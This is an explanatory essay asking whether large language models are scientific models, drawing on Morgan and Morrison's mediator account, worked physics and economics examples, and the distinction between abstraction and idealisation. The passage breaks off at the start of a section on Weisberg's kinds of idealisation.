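# Are language models scientific models? Abstraction, idealisation and the representation of meaning after Morgan and Morrison

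## What does it mean to ask whether a language model is a scientific model?

A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a computer program trained to assign probabilities to the next piece of a text. A scientific model is an object, equation or program that researchers study to learn about something else, which philosophers call the model's target. Watson and Crick's metal double helix, for example, was a scientific model whose target was DNA. Philosophers and linguists disagree about whether large language models are also scientific models, and about what their target would be. One starting point for the debate is the work of Mary Morgan and Margaret Morrison, who argued in 1999 that scientific models are partly independent of both theory and data.

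### Two senses of "model"

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the word "model" "highly ambiguous", so the name alone doesn't settle whether a language model is a scientific model. In machine learning, a model is a mathematical function that a training procedure has fitted to data, so a language model is a probability distribution fitted to text. In physics or economics, a model is something that stands in for what is being studied.

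A program can be a language model without being a scientific model, because being a scientific model depends on how a thing is used. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* includes the US Army Corps of Engineers' model of San Francisco Bay among its stock examples. The Corps built this large basin of moving water in the 1950s to find out what a proposed set of dams would do to the real bay. If a landscape gardener had dug the same basin for ornament, the water would run the same way, but the basin would be a pond, because nobody would be using it to find out about anything. Similarly, a phone keyboard that suggests the next word contains a language model by the engineer's definition, since it assigns probabilities to text, but its owner uses it to finish messages rather than to study anything.

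Some philosophers include the user in the definition of a model. Bas van Fraassen holds that a model represents something only if an agent uses it for a purpose, as Ladyman and Nefdt report in *Are AI language models scientific models of language?* The user also needs grounds for applying the model's results to its target. For example, an engineer who measures the drag on a 1:100 model of a ship cannot multiply by a hundred to get the drag on the ship, because the relation between the two is complicated and nonlinear, and finding it takes a separate study.

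One kind of scientific model is close to what engineers mean by a model. An astronomer who tracks a planet throws out the faulty observations and draws a smooth curve through the rest. Philosophers call the curve a model of data, and scientists test their theories against it because the raw record is too messy. Ladyman and Nefdt accept that a successful language model is, in a similarly minimal sense, a good scientific model of the text it learned from. The open dispute is over whether it is a scientific model in any stronger sense. Ladyman and Nefdt are concerned with whether the accepted features of scientific modelling appear in research on and with language models, not with labels.

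### How a language model works

Millière and Buckner (2026) give the standard description in *The Philosophy of Language Models*. The program is an artificial neural network, made of layers of simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical weight. It works on tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The network first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. This initial vector is the same for "bank" in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans. Each layer then revises it using the surrounding text.

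Most of the revising depends on attention. The network computes three more vectors from each token's vector, called the query, the key and the value. It compares one token's query with the keys of the others by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the products, and a high total means that the other token is relevant. The network turns these totals into weights and adds the weighted sum of the values to the first token's vector. In models that write text from left to right, each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. After the fragment "The keys to the cabinet", for example, the next word should be "are" rather than "is", but the nearest noun is singular, so the network will get the verb right only if information about "keys" reaches the end of the fragment. Attention can move that information there. Each layer runs many such comparisons in parallel, and different ones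 can specialise in different relations between words.

After the last layer, the network converts the final vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. A separate procedure then produces text by picking a token, appending it and running the network again. Course slides from Vassar (2025) distinguish two ways of picking. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token and so gives the same text every time, while sampling draws at random according to the probabilities. Whoever runs the network chooses the method, so two users of the same network can get quite different prose.

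Training starts from random weights. The program takes a passage from a very large collection of text, a corpus, and at each position predicts the next token. It then adjusts all the weights slightly so as to make the token that actually occurred more probable. Nobody has to label anything, since the text supplies its own answers. The quantity that training reduces is the loss, and Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, explains it through surprisal. If the model gave the actual next token a probability q, the surprisal is −log q, measured in bits when the logarithm has base 2. The loss is the average over a text of T tokens:

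loss = −(1/T) Σₜ log q(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Suppose a model gives the four actual tokens of a short text the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. The surprisals are 1, 2, 3 and 2 bits, so the loss, which is their average, is 2 bits per token. Engineers often report the loss as perplexity, which here is 2² = 4, the same as for a choice among four equally likely tokens.

An identity from information theory shows what a lower loss amounts to. Let p be the distribution that the text really follows and q the model's distribution. The expected loss is the cross-entropy of the two, H(p,q) = −Σ p(x) log q(x), and it splits into two parts:

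H(p,q) = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

The loss equals the unpredictability of the text itself plus a penalty for the model's departure from the text's true distribution. The unpredictability is the entropy, H(p) = −Σ p(x) log p(x). The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p(x) log (p(x)/q(x)), which is never negative and is zero only when q and p agree. The identity follows from rewriting −log q as −log p + log (p/q) and averaging under p. Suppose writers follow some phrase with "are" three times in four and with "were" otherwise. The entropy is about 0.81 bits. A model that gives each word an even chance has a cross-entropy of 1 bit, so its penalty is about 0.19 bits. Further training can remove the penalty but not the entropy, because even a perfect model could not predict with certainty which word a given writer would choose.

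Recent figures from industry illustrate the identity and how little it reveals about language. In November 2026 OpenAI released the results of 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5, on a fixed set of its own code that it had kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham 2026) calculates from these results that the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. Because every model was tested on the same code, the entropy term is the same for all of them, and the whole improvement comes from a shrinking divergence. Newer models therefore fit that code much better, but the loss does not measure whether anybody could learn about programming, let alone English, by studying one of them. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026), the post that released the figures,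 describes the training of such predictors as "a much simpler and less interpretable process" than designing software for particular tasks.

The formula also leaves open what p describes. A corpus is a definite collection of documents, but the distribution behind it is a mathematical assumption. One may take p to describe this corpus, everything that people post online, or English as such, and the formula holds in each case. A modeller who wants to learn about one of these has to say which one and argue that the corpus is a fair sample of it.

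### Base models, post-training and assistants

Next-token training produces a base model, which Millière and Buckner describe as a capable completion engine that cannot reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation. Given a question, it may well produce more questions, as on an exam paper. Developers therefore train the network further, first on example prompts with suitable responses and then on human rankings of its answers, so that it is more likely to give helpful, honest and harmless ones. This post-training also teaches models to solve science problems and write code, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, whereas pretraining loss measures only the base model. The public often uses a larger system still. According to LMU's course notes, *Introduction to Large Language Models*, language models generally operate inside software that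 also searches the web, runs specialised computations and calls on other programs.

These differences affect what one could use a language model to study. A base model's q is trained to approximate the p of its corpus. Post-training changes this target, because developers deliberately move q away from how people write and towards how they want an assistant to answer. The content of a deployed assistant's sentence may also come from a web page that the software has just fetched. *Modelling Language using Large Language Models* (Grindrod 2024) defends the view that such networks can serve as scientific models, but sets these complications aside by considering an idealised network without guardrails or training to sound friendly. That is a reasonable way to test the principle, but it leaves open how far the conclusion applies to commercial assistants.

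Millière and Buckner call it the redescription fallacy to infer that a language model only predicts tokens because it was trained to predict them. The inference overlooks post-training, which optimises the network for other things, and treats the training objective as a full description of what the system does. A network may get better at prediction by acquiring some other ability, such as translation, and we can find out whether it has only by studying the trained network. We therefore cannot tell from the training objective alone whether language models are models of anything beyond text.

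### Models as subordinate to theory

For much of the twentieth century, philosophers of science would have given this question little attention, because they treated models as accessories to theories. On the syntactic view, which came out of the Vienna Circle and logical empiricism, a theory is a set of sentences in a formal language. Some are axioms and laws in a theoretical vocabulary ("molecule", "proton"). Others, called correspondence sentences, connect that vocabulary to observation. For example, one might equate the T in the gas law PV = nRT with the reading on a reliable thermometer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Structure of Scientific Theories* (2015) gives an example from the logician Hans Hermes, who defined the ratio of two masses in a single line of predicate logic. Roughly, if two bodies collide and stop, their masses are in inverse ratio to their speeds before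 the collision. Hermes did not supply the correspondence sentences that would connect this definition to any actual mass.

On the syntactic view, a model is another interpretation of a theory's formalism. For example, billiard balls are a model of the kinetic theory of gases if the sentences of its mathematics are all true when their terms refer to billiard balls. Rudolf Carnap and Carl Hempel thought such models were dispensable, and at best an aid to teaching, because the theory already contained everything of substance, but Ernest Nagel and Richard Braithwaite thought models could help suggest new ideas.

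The semantic view gives models a much larger role by identifying a theory with a family of models instead of a set of sentences. Most of its defenders take these models to be mathematical structures. The notion comes from logic, where a model of a theory is any structure that makes all the theory's sentences true. A logician's model can also be a scientist's model. Newton's picture of two perfect spheres attracting each other in empty space satisfies the axioms of mechanics and also represents the sun and the earth. But satisfying axioms is different from representing part of the world. Even on the semantic view, models have no role outside the theories they make up.

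A language model fits neither scheme well. Nobody obtained its weights by reinterpreting the axioms of a grammar, and linguists have no agreed theory whose family of models it would belong to. Researchers can study the network long before anyone writes down a theory that it satisfies, if anyone ever does. The Lotka–Volterra equations, which describe the rise and fall of predator and prey populations, are another awkward case. They came from commonsense assumptions about the animals and the mathematics of differential equations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on models notes that no theory of predation or population growth went into them, yet ecologists treat them as a textbook example of a model. Cases of this sort persuaded many philosophers that models depend less on theory than either view allows, and Morgan and Morrison's account is one result.

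### Three questions

If a scientific model need not be derived from a theory, do language models qualify? Ladyman and Nefdt think they do, and so does Grindrod. The linguist Marco Baroni goes further and proposes that the networks are themselves linguistic theories. Grindrod replies that a theory has to explain as well as predict, and that a language model at most represents a language, so the theory still has to be written. To answer the question, we need an account of what makes something a model, and we need to look at what researchers do with these networks.

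If language models are scientific models, the candidates for their target include the training text, the conventions that a community of speakers shares, and a single speaker's knowledge of language. What counts as a defect depends on the target. Language models train on vastly more language than any child hears, which is a serious objection to treating them as models of how children learn, but a much weaker one if the target is the shared conventions.

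A linguist might use a network to represent English with great success even if nothing inside the network was about anything. The Corps' engineers used their basin in this way. When they watched the water rise at one end, they took it to stand for the tide coming in from the Pacific, but the basin had no states of its own that could be right or wrong about the Pacific. The engineers supplied the interpretation. Language models, unlike basins, take in and produce sentences about tides, so the comparison leaves open whether their internal states have content that does not depend on a linguist's reading of them. The claim that they do needs separate evidence, however good the network proves to be as a model of language.

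## How do models work, according to Morgan and Morrison?

Mary Morgan is a historian of economics, and Margaret Morrison (1954–2021) was a philosopher of physics. They published their account in *Models as Mediators*, a book of case studies from economics and physics. According to Falkenburg and Hartmann (2021) in *Models, Unification, and Simulations*, the book came out of a project that Morrison began in Berlin in 1995–96, in a research group that also included biologists and urban planners. In *Models as mediating instruments*, the chapter that sets out the book's approach, Morgan and Morrison (1999) argue that a model can connect a theory with the world because it is partly independent of both. They call such a model a mediator. Their argument has four elements: how scientists build models, what they use them for, how models represent, and how people learn from them.

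### Building a model

No theory or set of measurements contains instructions for building a model of a particular thing, so the modeller has to bring in other material. Nancy Cartwright, who wrote the book's chapter on superconductors, mocked the opposite view as treating theory like a vending machine that takes in a problem and drops out a finished model. Frigg (2022) reports her objections in *Models and Theories*. Quantum theory doesn't specify what a real superconductor is made of, or which approximations will make its equations solvable. The Ginzburg–Landau model of superconductors also combines pieces of three theories: electrodynamics, quantum mechanics and thermodynamics.

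Economists work in a similar way. In *Built-in justification*, Boumans (1999) studied models of the business cycle, the recurrent rise and fall of economic activity, and compared making one to inventing a recipe. Boumans and Herfeld explain in *Progress in Economics* that the ingredients can include theoretical notions, metaphors, mathematical techniques, policy views, data and "stylized facts" (rough regularities that economists take as established). The modeller has to blend them into something new.

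Boumans and Herfeld's own example starts with Jan Tinbergen in the 1930s. Tinbergen pictured the business cycle as a regular swing that the economy keeps up by itself, so he looked for equations whose solutions were sine waves. One can see the difficulty in the simplest equation for a swing, where y is the distance of output from its trend:

y″ + cy′ + ky = 0 (with k > 0)

If c is positive, the swings die away. If c is negative, they grow without limit. They keep the same size only if c is exactly zero, and Ragnar Frisch objected that nobody can ever say that an empirical quantity exactly equals a given number. In 1933 Frisch published a model in which the swings do die away but random shocks keep starting new ones. Output at time t is then the sum of what remains of all the earlier shocks:

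y(t) = Σₖ Q(t − tₖ) eₖ

Here eₖ is the size of the shock at time tₖ, and Q describes how the effect of a single shock oscillates and fades. Economists came to call this the rocking-horse model, because a wooden horse knocked repeatedly at irregular moments still rocks in its own rhythm.

The shocks suited the dominant view in economics that an economy left to itself returns to a stable equilibrium, so the causes of the cycle must lie outside it. Frisch was also responding to Eugen Slutzky, who had taken the last digits of numbers drawn in a Russian government lottery, added them up ten at a time and obtained a series with waves much like a business cycle. The model therefore combines some economics, some mathematics of oscillation, an analogy with a toy and Slutzky's result. Morgan and Morrison have this kind of mixture in mind when they say that models are partly independent of theory and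 data.

Boumans also uses the business-cycle models to argue that testing begins before a model is finished. While still building these models, their makers had to satisfy theoretical, mathematical and statistical requirements and make the models useful for policy. Meeting all these requirements at once gives a model some justification. That justification may be weak, because the modeller chose the ingredients and could adjust them until they fitted. Successfully predicting data that had not been used to build the model would count for more.

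### Instruments that represent

Morgan and Morrison hold that this independence allows models to work as instruments. A hammer is separate from the nail and the wall it joins, which also makes it useful for many other jobs, but we learn little about walls by looking at it. A thermometer is also separate from the water it stands in, but the height of its mercury represents the water's temperature, so we can learn about the water by reading it. Models resemble the thermometer in this respect. For Morgan and Morrison, representation distinguishes "a simple tool" from "a tool of investigation".

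Scientists use models as instruments to develop new theories, explore the consequences of existing ones, help with measurements and, in a central bank for example, decide whether to change interest rates. Some philosophers, including Morgan and Morrison, go further and say that models can literally be measuring instruments. Boge, in *Models: Measuring or Cognitive Instruments?*, rejects this and calls them cognitive instruments, which he regards as a separate source of insight. Models differ from thermometers in at least one way. Heat flows from warm water into a thermometer's mercury whether or not anyone understands thermometers, whereas a change in the economy doesn't alter an economist's equations until somebody enters new figures.

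Morgan and Morrison describe a model as a partial "rendering" of its target, not a mirror of it. The rendering may leave out much of the target or translate it into another form, such as a diagram or a set of equations. A model may render a part of the world, a theory, or both at once. Newton's two spheres, for example, render his mechanics as well as the sun and the earth.

Since a rendering is selective, one cannot learn much just by looking at it. Morgan and Morrison say that people learn from models by building and manipulating them. Morgan's chapter follows the American economist Irving Fisher, who studied money by working with models of it. His equation of exchange is MV = PY, where M is the amount of money, V the speed at which it changes hands, P the price level and Y the volume of trade. Suppose M is 100, V is 5 and Y is 250, so that P is 2. If M rises to 110 while V and Y stay the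 same, P has to rise to 2.2. If Y also grows by a tenth, P stays at 2. Working through such cases shows which quantities constrain which. Manipulating the equation cannot show whether V stays constant when a government prints money, because that depends on how the economy behaves.

### Prandtl's boundary layer

The book's fullest example of a mediator is in Morrison's chapter. At the start of the twentieth century, physicists had two theories of moving fluids and could not use either to calculate the drag on a solid body. The older theory treats a fluid as ideal, meaning that it has no viscosity, or internal friction. Its equations are often solvable, but they imply that a body moving steadily through water meets no resistance. The other theory, expressed in the Navier–Stokes equations, includes viscosity, but nobody could solve those equations for the cases that mattered. Although water's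 viscosity is very small, ignoring it gives zero drag again.

Ludwig Prandtl built a water tunnel in which he could watch the flow past solid bodies. Most of the water moved as if it had no friction, but close to the surface of the body he saw a thin layer in which friction was strong. Water touching the surface sticks to it, while water a short way out moves at nearly the full speed of the stream. Friction depends on viscosity and on how steeply the speed changes, so even a slightly viscous fluid exerts considerable drag if the change happens over a very short distance.

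Prandtl then divided the fluid on paper as he had seen it divide in the tunnel. Outside the layer he used the theory of ideal fluids. Inside it he kept viscosity, but the thinness of the layer allowed him to drop most of the difficult terms. For a steady flow in two dimensions this leaves

u ∂u/∂x + v ∂u/∂y = −(1/ρ) dp/dx + ν ∂²u/∂y²

where x runs along the surface and y away from it, u and v are the speeds in those directions, ρ is the density, p the pressure and ν the viscosity divided by the density. The last term is the friction. The two regions have to agree where they meet: the ideal-fluid solution supplies the pressure for the equation of the layer, and u has to approach the speed of the outer flow at the layer's edge.

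Comparing the sizes of the terms gives a rough estimate of the layer's thickness δ. For a body of length L in a stream of speed U, the terms on the left are of order U²/L and the friction term is of order νU/δ². Friction matters where the two are about equal, so δ is roughly √(νL/U). For water, ν is about one millionth of a square metre per second, so a body ten centimetres long in a stream moving at ten centimetres a second has a layer about a millimetre thick.

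Each theory had been useless for this problem by itself, but the model let Prandtl use both. He had to see the layer before he knew which simplifications made sense, so he did not get the model just by simplifying the full equations until they became manageable. Yet the model is only partly independent of theory, because its solutions still depend on the structure of the classical equations, as da Costa and French (2000) point out in *Models, Theories, and Structures*.

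Morrison (1999), in *Models as autonomous agents*, asks how a model can give us information about the world if it rests on assumptions we know to be false. Physicists treat the electron as a point, for instance, and Prandtl's model treats the water outside the layer as frictionless. She answers that models explain by showing how some features of a system depend on others, which she calls "structural dependencies". Prandtl's model shows how drag depends on what happens in a millimetre of water. Nobody could have read this dependence off the general equations of fluid motion, although they apply to the same water. Morrison metaphorically calls models "autonomous agents" because they show such dependencies themselves.

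### Incompatible nuclei and the Ising model

Prandtl's two regions fit together, but physicists also use models that contradict each other. The liquid-drop model treats an atomic nucleus as a drop of charged fluid. Protons and neutrons attract only their near neighbours, as molecules in a drop do, so the energy B that holds the nucleus together grows with its volume, less a deduction for particles at the surface and another for the repulsion between protons. Leaving out two smaller terms,

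B ≈ aA − bA^(2/3) − cZ²/A^(1/3)

where A is the number of protons and neutrons together, Z is the number of protons, and a, b and c are constants that physicists fit to measured nuclei. If the drop stretches, its surface grows, which costs energy, but the protons move apart, which releases some. In a heavy nucleus the release can outweigh the cost, and the drop splits. The model thus accounts for fission.

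The shell model treats the same particles as if each moved independently in an average field, filling shells as electrons do in an atom. It accounts for the angular momentum of nuclei and for the unusual stability of those with 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 or 126 protons or neutrons. The two models cannot both be accurate, since a particle that constantly jostles its neighbours is not moving independently of them. Morgan and Morrison conclude that such a model is legitimate because of how well it performs in a particular context, such as the study of fission, and that physicists do not judge it by whether it depicts the nucleus accurately.

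Da Costa and French think the example shows less independence than this suggests. The "liquid" has to obey the quantum statistics of particles that cannot share a state, which no ordinary liquid does, and the shell model draws on the mathematical theory of symmetry groups. Both models are independent of quantum chromodynamics, the fundamental theory of the forces inside the nucleus, but not of theory in general. Physicists may also reconcile the two models one day. Morrison herself became less comfortable with the case. Falkenburg and Hartmann report that by 2011 she thought the various models of turbulence complement one another harmlessly, but the inconsistency of the nuclear models is a serious philosophical problem. The nuclear models' success in two contexts does not help much in determining what a nucleus is like, because they give contrary answers.

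The Ising model is a different kind of exception, because it may not be a picture of anything in particular. It consists of a grid of "spins", each of which can only be up or down, and neighbouring spins tend to align, as the Max Planck Institute of Quantum Optics describes it in *Classical physics in a spin*. If we write up as +1 and down as −1, the energy is

E = −J Σ sᵢsⱼ

with the sum taken over neighbouring pairs and J a positive constant. At high temperatures the spins point at random. Below a critical temperature T_c most of them line up, and the grid becomes magnetised. Just below T_c the magnetisation grows in proportion to (T_c − T)^β, and in three dimensions β is about 0.33.

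Although no real magnet is a grid of arrows with two positions, physicists find about the same value of β in some real magnets, and also in fluids, where the quantity that grows is the difference in density between the liquid and its vapour. Systems with quite different parts can behave alike near a critical point, and physicists group such systems into a universality class. R. I. G. Hughes, in his chapter of the 1999 book, therefore calls the Ising model a "representative" of such a class and not a "representation" of a physical system. A portrait of a wolf is a representation of the animal, whereas a wolf in a zoo is a representative of wolves because it is one of them. The Ising model behaves like the other members of its class near the critical point, so a physicist can study it to learn how they behave there. A model can therefore be informative even if its parts do not resemble those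 of the target. The physicist still needs grounds for putting the model and target in the same class, which here come from the measured exponents and the theory behind them.

### What the account leaves open

Readers of the 1999 chapter often overlook that Morgan and Morrison say they have no theory of what a model is and no criteria for deciding what counts as one. They start from things scientists already call models and describe how those work. Partial independence is therefore no test of whether something is a scientific model. A historical novel draws on records, general ideas about society and a good deal of invention, so it is also partly independent of theory and data, but that doesn't make it a scientific model. Nor does partial independence make a neural network one. Morrison later denied that a general account of models is possible. According to Falkenburg and Hartmann, she argued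 in her last book, *Reconstructing Reality* (2015), that every available general account fails to cover some standard example of a model or simulation.

The other limit is that Morgan and Morrison do not use the word "instrument" as an instrumentalist would. They reject the view that models are simply devices for getting predictions, with no further question about what they show about the world. Models are useful in investigation because they represent, just as a thermometer is useful because its reading stands for a temperature. Morrison also distinguishes accepting a model as a source of reliable information about real systems from accepting it merely because its predictions succeed. Other philosophers have since taken the comparison further, in a school that treats models chiefly as human-made tools and has Tarja Knuuttila as a leading member. In *Representation and Artefactualism*, Sartori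 traces this school to the 1999 account.

### Is autonomy about origins or about use?

Most of the criticism of the account concerns what it means for a model to be autonomous. It could mean that the model is independent in its construction, because scientists did not derive it from a theory, or in its function, because they can use it without going back to the theory. Morgan and Morrison assert both and use the first to explain the second. Frigg treats independence in construction as the most important part of their view, while da Costa and French quote Morrison's phrase "functionally autonomous".

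Da Costa and French consider the claim true but unremarkable as a thesis about where models come from. They write that nobody in their right mind thinks all models are deduced from theories. They add that a model's independence from theory is often "relative and only temporary". In 1935, for example, the brothers Fritz and Heinz London published a model of superconductivity that nobody could derive from quantum theory. Fritz London expected a derivation to follow, and physicists had a quantum theory of superconductivity about twenty years later.

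Mathematicians can now derive Prandtl's boundary-layer equations from the Navier–Stokes equations by letting the viscosity become very small. The derivation removes much of the model's independence of origin, but engineers who want to know the drag on a wing have the same reasons as before to use it. Autonomy of use can therefore outlast autonomy of origin, which makes the thesis about use the more durable of the two. This also creates a difficulty for Morgan and Morrison, who explain a model's usefulness as an instrument by its partial independence in construction. If a model that follows from a theory can still serve well as an instrument, then partial independence is not what makes it one. Newton's model of two spheres, for example, follows closely from his laws, and astronomers have learned a great deal by manipulating it.

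Morrison also claimed that models represent phenomena in a way that theories cannot. In fluid dynamics and nuclear physics, she wrote, models "provide the only mechanism that allows us to represent and understand" what experiments reveal. But Da Costa and French point out that she describes models as containing "more detail" about structural dependencies than theory does, which implies that theory contains some. Frigg notes that in 2007 she ascribed a representational function to theories too, so she did not keep the claim in its strong form.

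### Can the semantic view absorb the cases?

The semantic view identifies a theory with a family of models, so it seems to have no room for a model that belongs to no theory. Da Costa and French defend the view by arguing that it concerns what models are, regardless of how scientists arrived at them. One can describe any model as a mathematical structure, whether scientists deduced it or developed it through experiments in a water tunnel.

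They also adapt the view to unfinished models. An ordinary relation either holds between two things or does not. A partial relation has three components: R₁, the pairs for which it holds; R₂, the pairs for which it fails; and R₃, the pairs for which the matter is still open. A nucleus and a liquid drop, for example, are both held together by a short-range attraction, but the nucleus does not behave as a classical fluid. Physicists develop the model by investigating the features that are still undecided. The scheme neatly describes a model in progress, but it does not help anyone decide which open feature to investigate first.

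The longest dispute has been over the Londons' model. A superconductor has almost no electrical resistance. If that were all, a metal that became superconducting inside a magnetic field would keep the field trapped within it, but experiments in 1933 showed that the metal expels the field. The Londons postulated a new relation between the current j and the magnetic field B:

∇ × j = −B/(μ₀λ²)

Here μ₀ is a constant of electromagnetism and λ is a length. Together with Maxwell's equations, the new equation implies that the field fades with depth x below the surface as e^(−x/λ), which fits the experiments. Cartwright, Towfic Shomar and Mauricio Suárez argued that the equation neither follows from electromagnetic theory nor corrects an idealisation in it, and that the Londons adopted it because of the phenomenon. Steven French and James Ladyman (who now, with Nefdt, defends language models as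 scientific models) replied that the Londons had reinterpreted the phenomenon within Maxwell's theory, by treating a superconductor as something like a diamagnet, a material that opposes an applied field.

Frigg judges that the debate has reached a stalemate, but he points out that French and Ladyman's reply weakens the semantic view. They accept that some models do not follow logically from a theory. To still count the Londons' model as part of electromagnetic theory, they have to let a theory include models that do not satisfy its fundamental equations. This relaxed view can accommodate Prandtl's model, the Londons' model and probably any other, but it no longer implies that models are subordinate to theories, the claim Morgan and Morrison set out to deny.

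Frederick Suppe, another defender of the semantic view, agreed that scientists develop many models independently of theories. He asked "So what?" and said that the view had never been meant to cover every scientific model. This concedes most of Morgan and Morrison's point, though other advocates had promised a single account of all the kinds of model that scientists use. It remains uncertain how common independent models are. Morgan and Morrison say that their examples "are not the exception but the rule", but Frigg knows of no statistics that would confirm or refute this. A book of selected case studies can show that such models exist and matter, but not that most models are like them.

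A last difficulty is that a mediator has to be distinct from what it mediates between, and scientists do not always separate models from theories. When Daniela Bailer-Jones interviewed nine physicists, their views ranged from seeing no real difference between the two to regarding theories as more general. Morrison took something close to the latter view in 2007, when she reserved the word "theory" for a core of general principles, such as Newton's laws of motion and gravitation, and assigned to models the approximations and case-specific detail that scientists add in order to use it. Frigg complains that she introduces the core by examples and never analyses it. Even so, her distinction bears on Baroni's proposal that neural networks are themselves linguistic theories. By Morrison's standard, a trained network is much more like a model than a theory, because it consists of billions of numbers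 fitted to one corpus under one set of engineering choices, and nobody has yet extracted a core of general principles about language from it, if it contains one.

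## How do abstraction and idealisation differ?

Morgan and Morrison mention abstraction and idealisation when they describe how scientists arrive at a partial rendering of a target, but develop no theory of either, so the theory has to come from other philosophers.

Most accounts now start by distinguishing abstraction, in which the modeller leaves out features of the target but still describes it truly, from idealisation, in which the modeller treats the target as having features that it clearly doesn't have. Godfrey-Smith (2006) draws this distinction in *Abstractions, Idealizations, and Evolutionary Biology*, as Martin Jones had a year earlier. Jones, whom Sanchez Dorado quotes in *Abstraction as Strategy*, describes abstraction as "complete silence" about the missing features.

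Frigg, in *Models and Theories*, illustrates abstraction and idealisation with a teacher who wants to calculate how children move on a school swing. She abstracts when she ignores the blue seat, the pine frame and the neighbours who donated it. She idealises when she treats the ropes as rigid rods without mass, the child as a single point and the air as absent. Not every false description is an idealisation, since describing a rope as a cube of jelly does not idealise it. Nor does an idealisation have to be nearly true. Economists study markets with two goods and two perfectly rational traders, and no real market is close to that. Frigg finds counterexamples to each general definition of idealisation he considers and doubts that there is a correct one.

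A simple model from population genetics contains both abstraction and idealisation. Let p be the frequency of one variant of a gene, w the average number of copies that each copy of it leaves in the next generation, and w̄ the same average for all variants. The next generation's frequency is then

p′ = p · w/w̄

Suppose a gene variant has frequency p = 0.5 and leaves an average of w = 1.1 copies, while the only other variant leaves 1.0. The mean, w̄, is then 1.05, and p rises to about 0.524 in the next generation. Godfrey-Smith counts describing a population by its gene frequencies at one place in the genome as an abstraction. But the model's population is also infinite, which is an idealisation because p also changes by chance in a finite population. For N individuals with two copies each, the standard deviation of this chance change is √(p(1−p)/2N) per generation. It is 0.05 with 50 individuals,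 about twice the effect of selection in this example, and less than 0.0004 with a million.

### When an omission distorts

The contrast is harder to apply than these examples suggest, because one can describe both as leaving something out. The teacher leaves out both the blue paint and friction. Steffen Ducheyne concluded that idealisation is a kind of abstraction.

Yet friction differs from paint once the teacher writes an equation. If m is the child's mass, a the acceleration along the arc and θ the angle of the ropes from the vertical, she writes

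ma = −mg sin θ

Newton's law relates acceleration to the total force. By putting only gravity on the right-hand side of the equation, the teacher has set friction to zero, even if she meant only to leave it out. Godfrey-Smith observes that in mathematics it is often hard to just omit something, and one has to imagine it away. Jones's solution, which Frigg adopts, is to count an omission as an abstraction only if the model represents nothing of that kind. Omitting a force makes the swing model false because the model represents forces, but omitting a colour doesn't, since it represents no colours at all.

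The line between abstraction and idealisation therefore depends on how the user interprets the model. Suppose the teacher reads −mg sin θ only as gravity's contribution, allowing that other forces may also act. That is true of the real swing, but she can no longer calculate how the child will move, because the motion depends on the total force. Nancy Cartwright used "abstraction" in roughly this sense in 1989. Frigg explains that, for her, an abstract claim isolates one factor and describes what it does by itself.

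Arnon Levy objects that Jones and Godfrey-Smith tie abstraction too closely to truth. He treats abstraction as comparative, so the more abstract of two descriptions of the same subject is the one with less detail. *Moving Targets and Models of Nothing* (Stuart and Kozlov 2024) gives the example that "mammal" is more abstract than "chipmunk". If I report a mammal in the hedge and you report a chipmunk, my report is more abstract, even if the animal is a blackbird and we are both wrong. Levy's account also lets us compare how abstract two idealised models are, which is useful because nearly all models are idealised in some respect.

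Demetris Portides objects to talk of omission for a different reason. Modellers seldom have a full description of the target from which to omit things. They attend to selected features, and the model may lack others that nobody has discovered yet. Portides regards abstraction and idealisation as two ways of applying one mental process, selective attention, and denies that the truth or falsity of the result can distinguish them. Stuart and Kozlov also reject the picture of abstraction as subtraction. Drawing on the history of abstract art, they argue that some scientific abstraction is "generative".

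Portides is surely right about how scientists build models. But we can still ask whether each omission from a finished model makes some part of the model false, and Jones's distinction requires no more than that. To answer, however, modellers need independent knowledge of the target, which they often lack.

### Correcting a pendulum

For the pendulum, physicists do have that knowledge, so they can remove its simplifications one at a time. A weight on a light string of length L obeys

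θ″ = −(g/L) sin θ

where g is 9.81 metres per second squared. The exact solution is awkward. For small angles, measured in radians, sin θ is close to θ, and if we replace one by the other the solution is a regular wave with period

T = 2π√(L/g)

For a string one metre long, this gives a period of about 2.006 seconds. The formula leaves out the width of the swing, although wide swings take longer than narrow ones. At 20°, or 0.349 radians, the sine is only 0.342, so replacing the sine with the angle exaggerates the force pulling the weight back by about 2% at the end of the swing and by less nearer the middle. Multiplying the period by 1 + θ₀²/16, where θ₀ is the largest angle, corrects it to a good approximation. At 20° the factor is 1.0076, which makes the period 2.021 seconds. A clock whose pendulum kept swinging at 20° but which counted each swing as 2.006 seconds would lose about 27 seconds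 an hour.

Many philosophers would call this an idealisation removed by correction. Frigg would call the small-angle step an approximation, since it replaces one mathematical expression with another, and how good the replacement is doesn't depend on whether pendulums exist. Treating the weight as a point is an idealisation even by his standard, because the weight is not a point. Physicists can correct that too. If the weight is a uniform ball of radius r and L is measured to its centre, the period grows by a factor of √(1 + 2r²/5L²). For a ball five centimetres in radius on the same pendulum, this adds about 0.05%, or a thousandth of a second, to the period.

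How much an idealisation matters depends on the question. Suppose air and friction halve the width of a pendulum's swing every five minutes. They lengthen the period by less than one part in a million, so we can ignore them for timekeeping. After an hour, though, the swing is 1/4096 of its original width, whereas the frictionless pendulum keeps swinging at its original width forever.

### Weisberg's three kinds

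Michael Weisberg's *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007) defines idealisation as intentionally introducing distortion into scientific theories, and classifies idealisations by the modeller's reasons for distorting. In Galilean idealisation, as with the pendulum, scientists simplify a problem because they cannot yet solve it as it stands, and they intend to put the complications back later.

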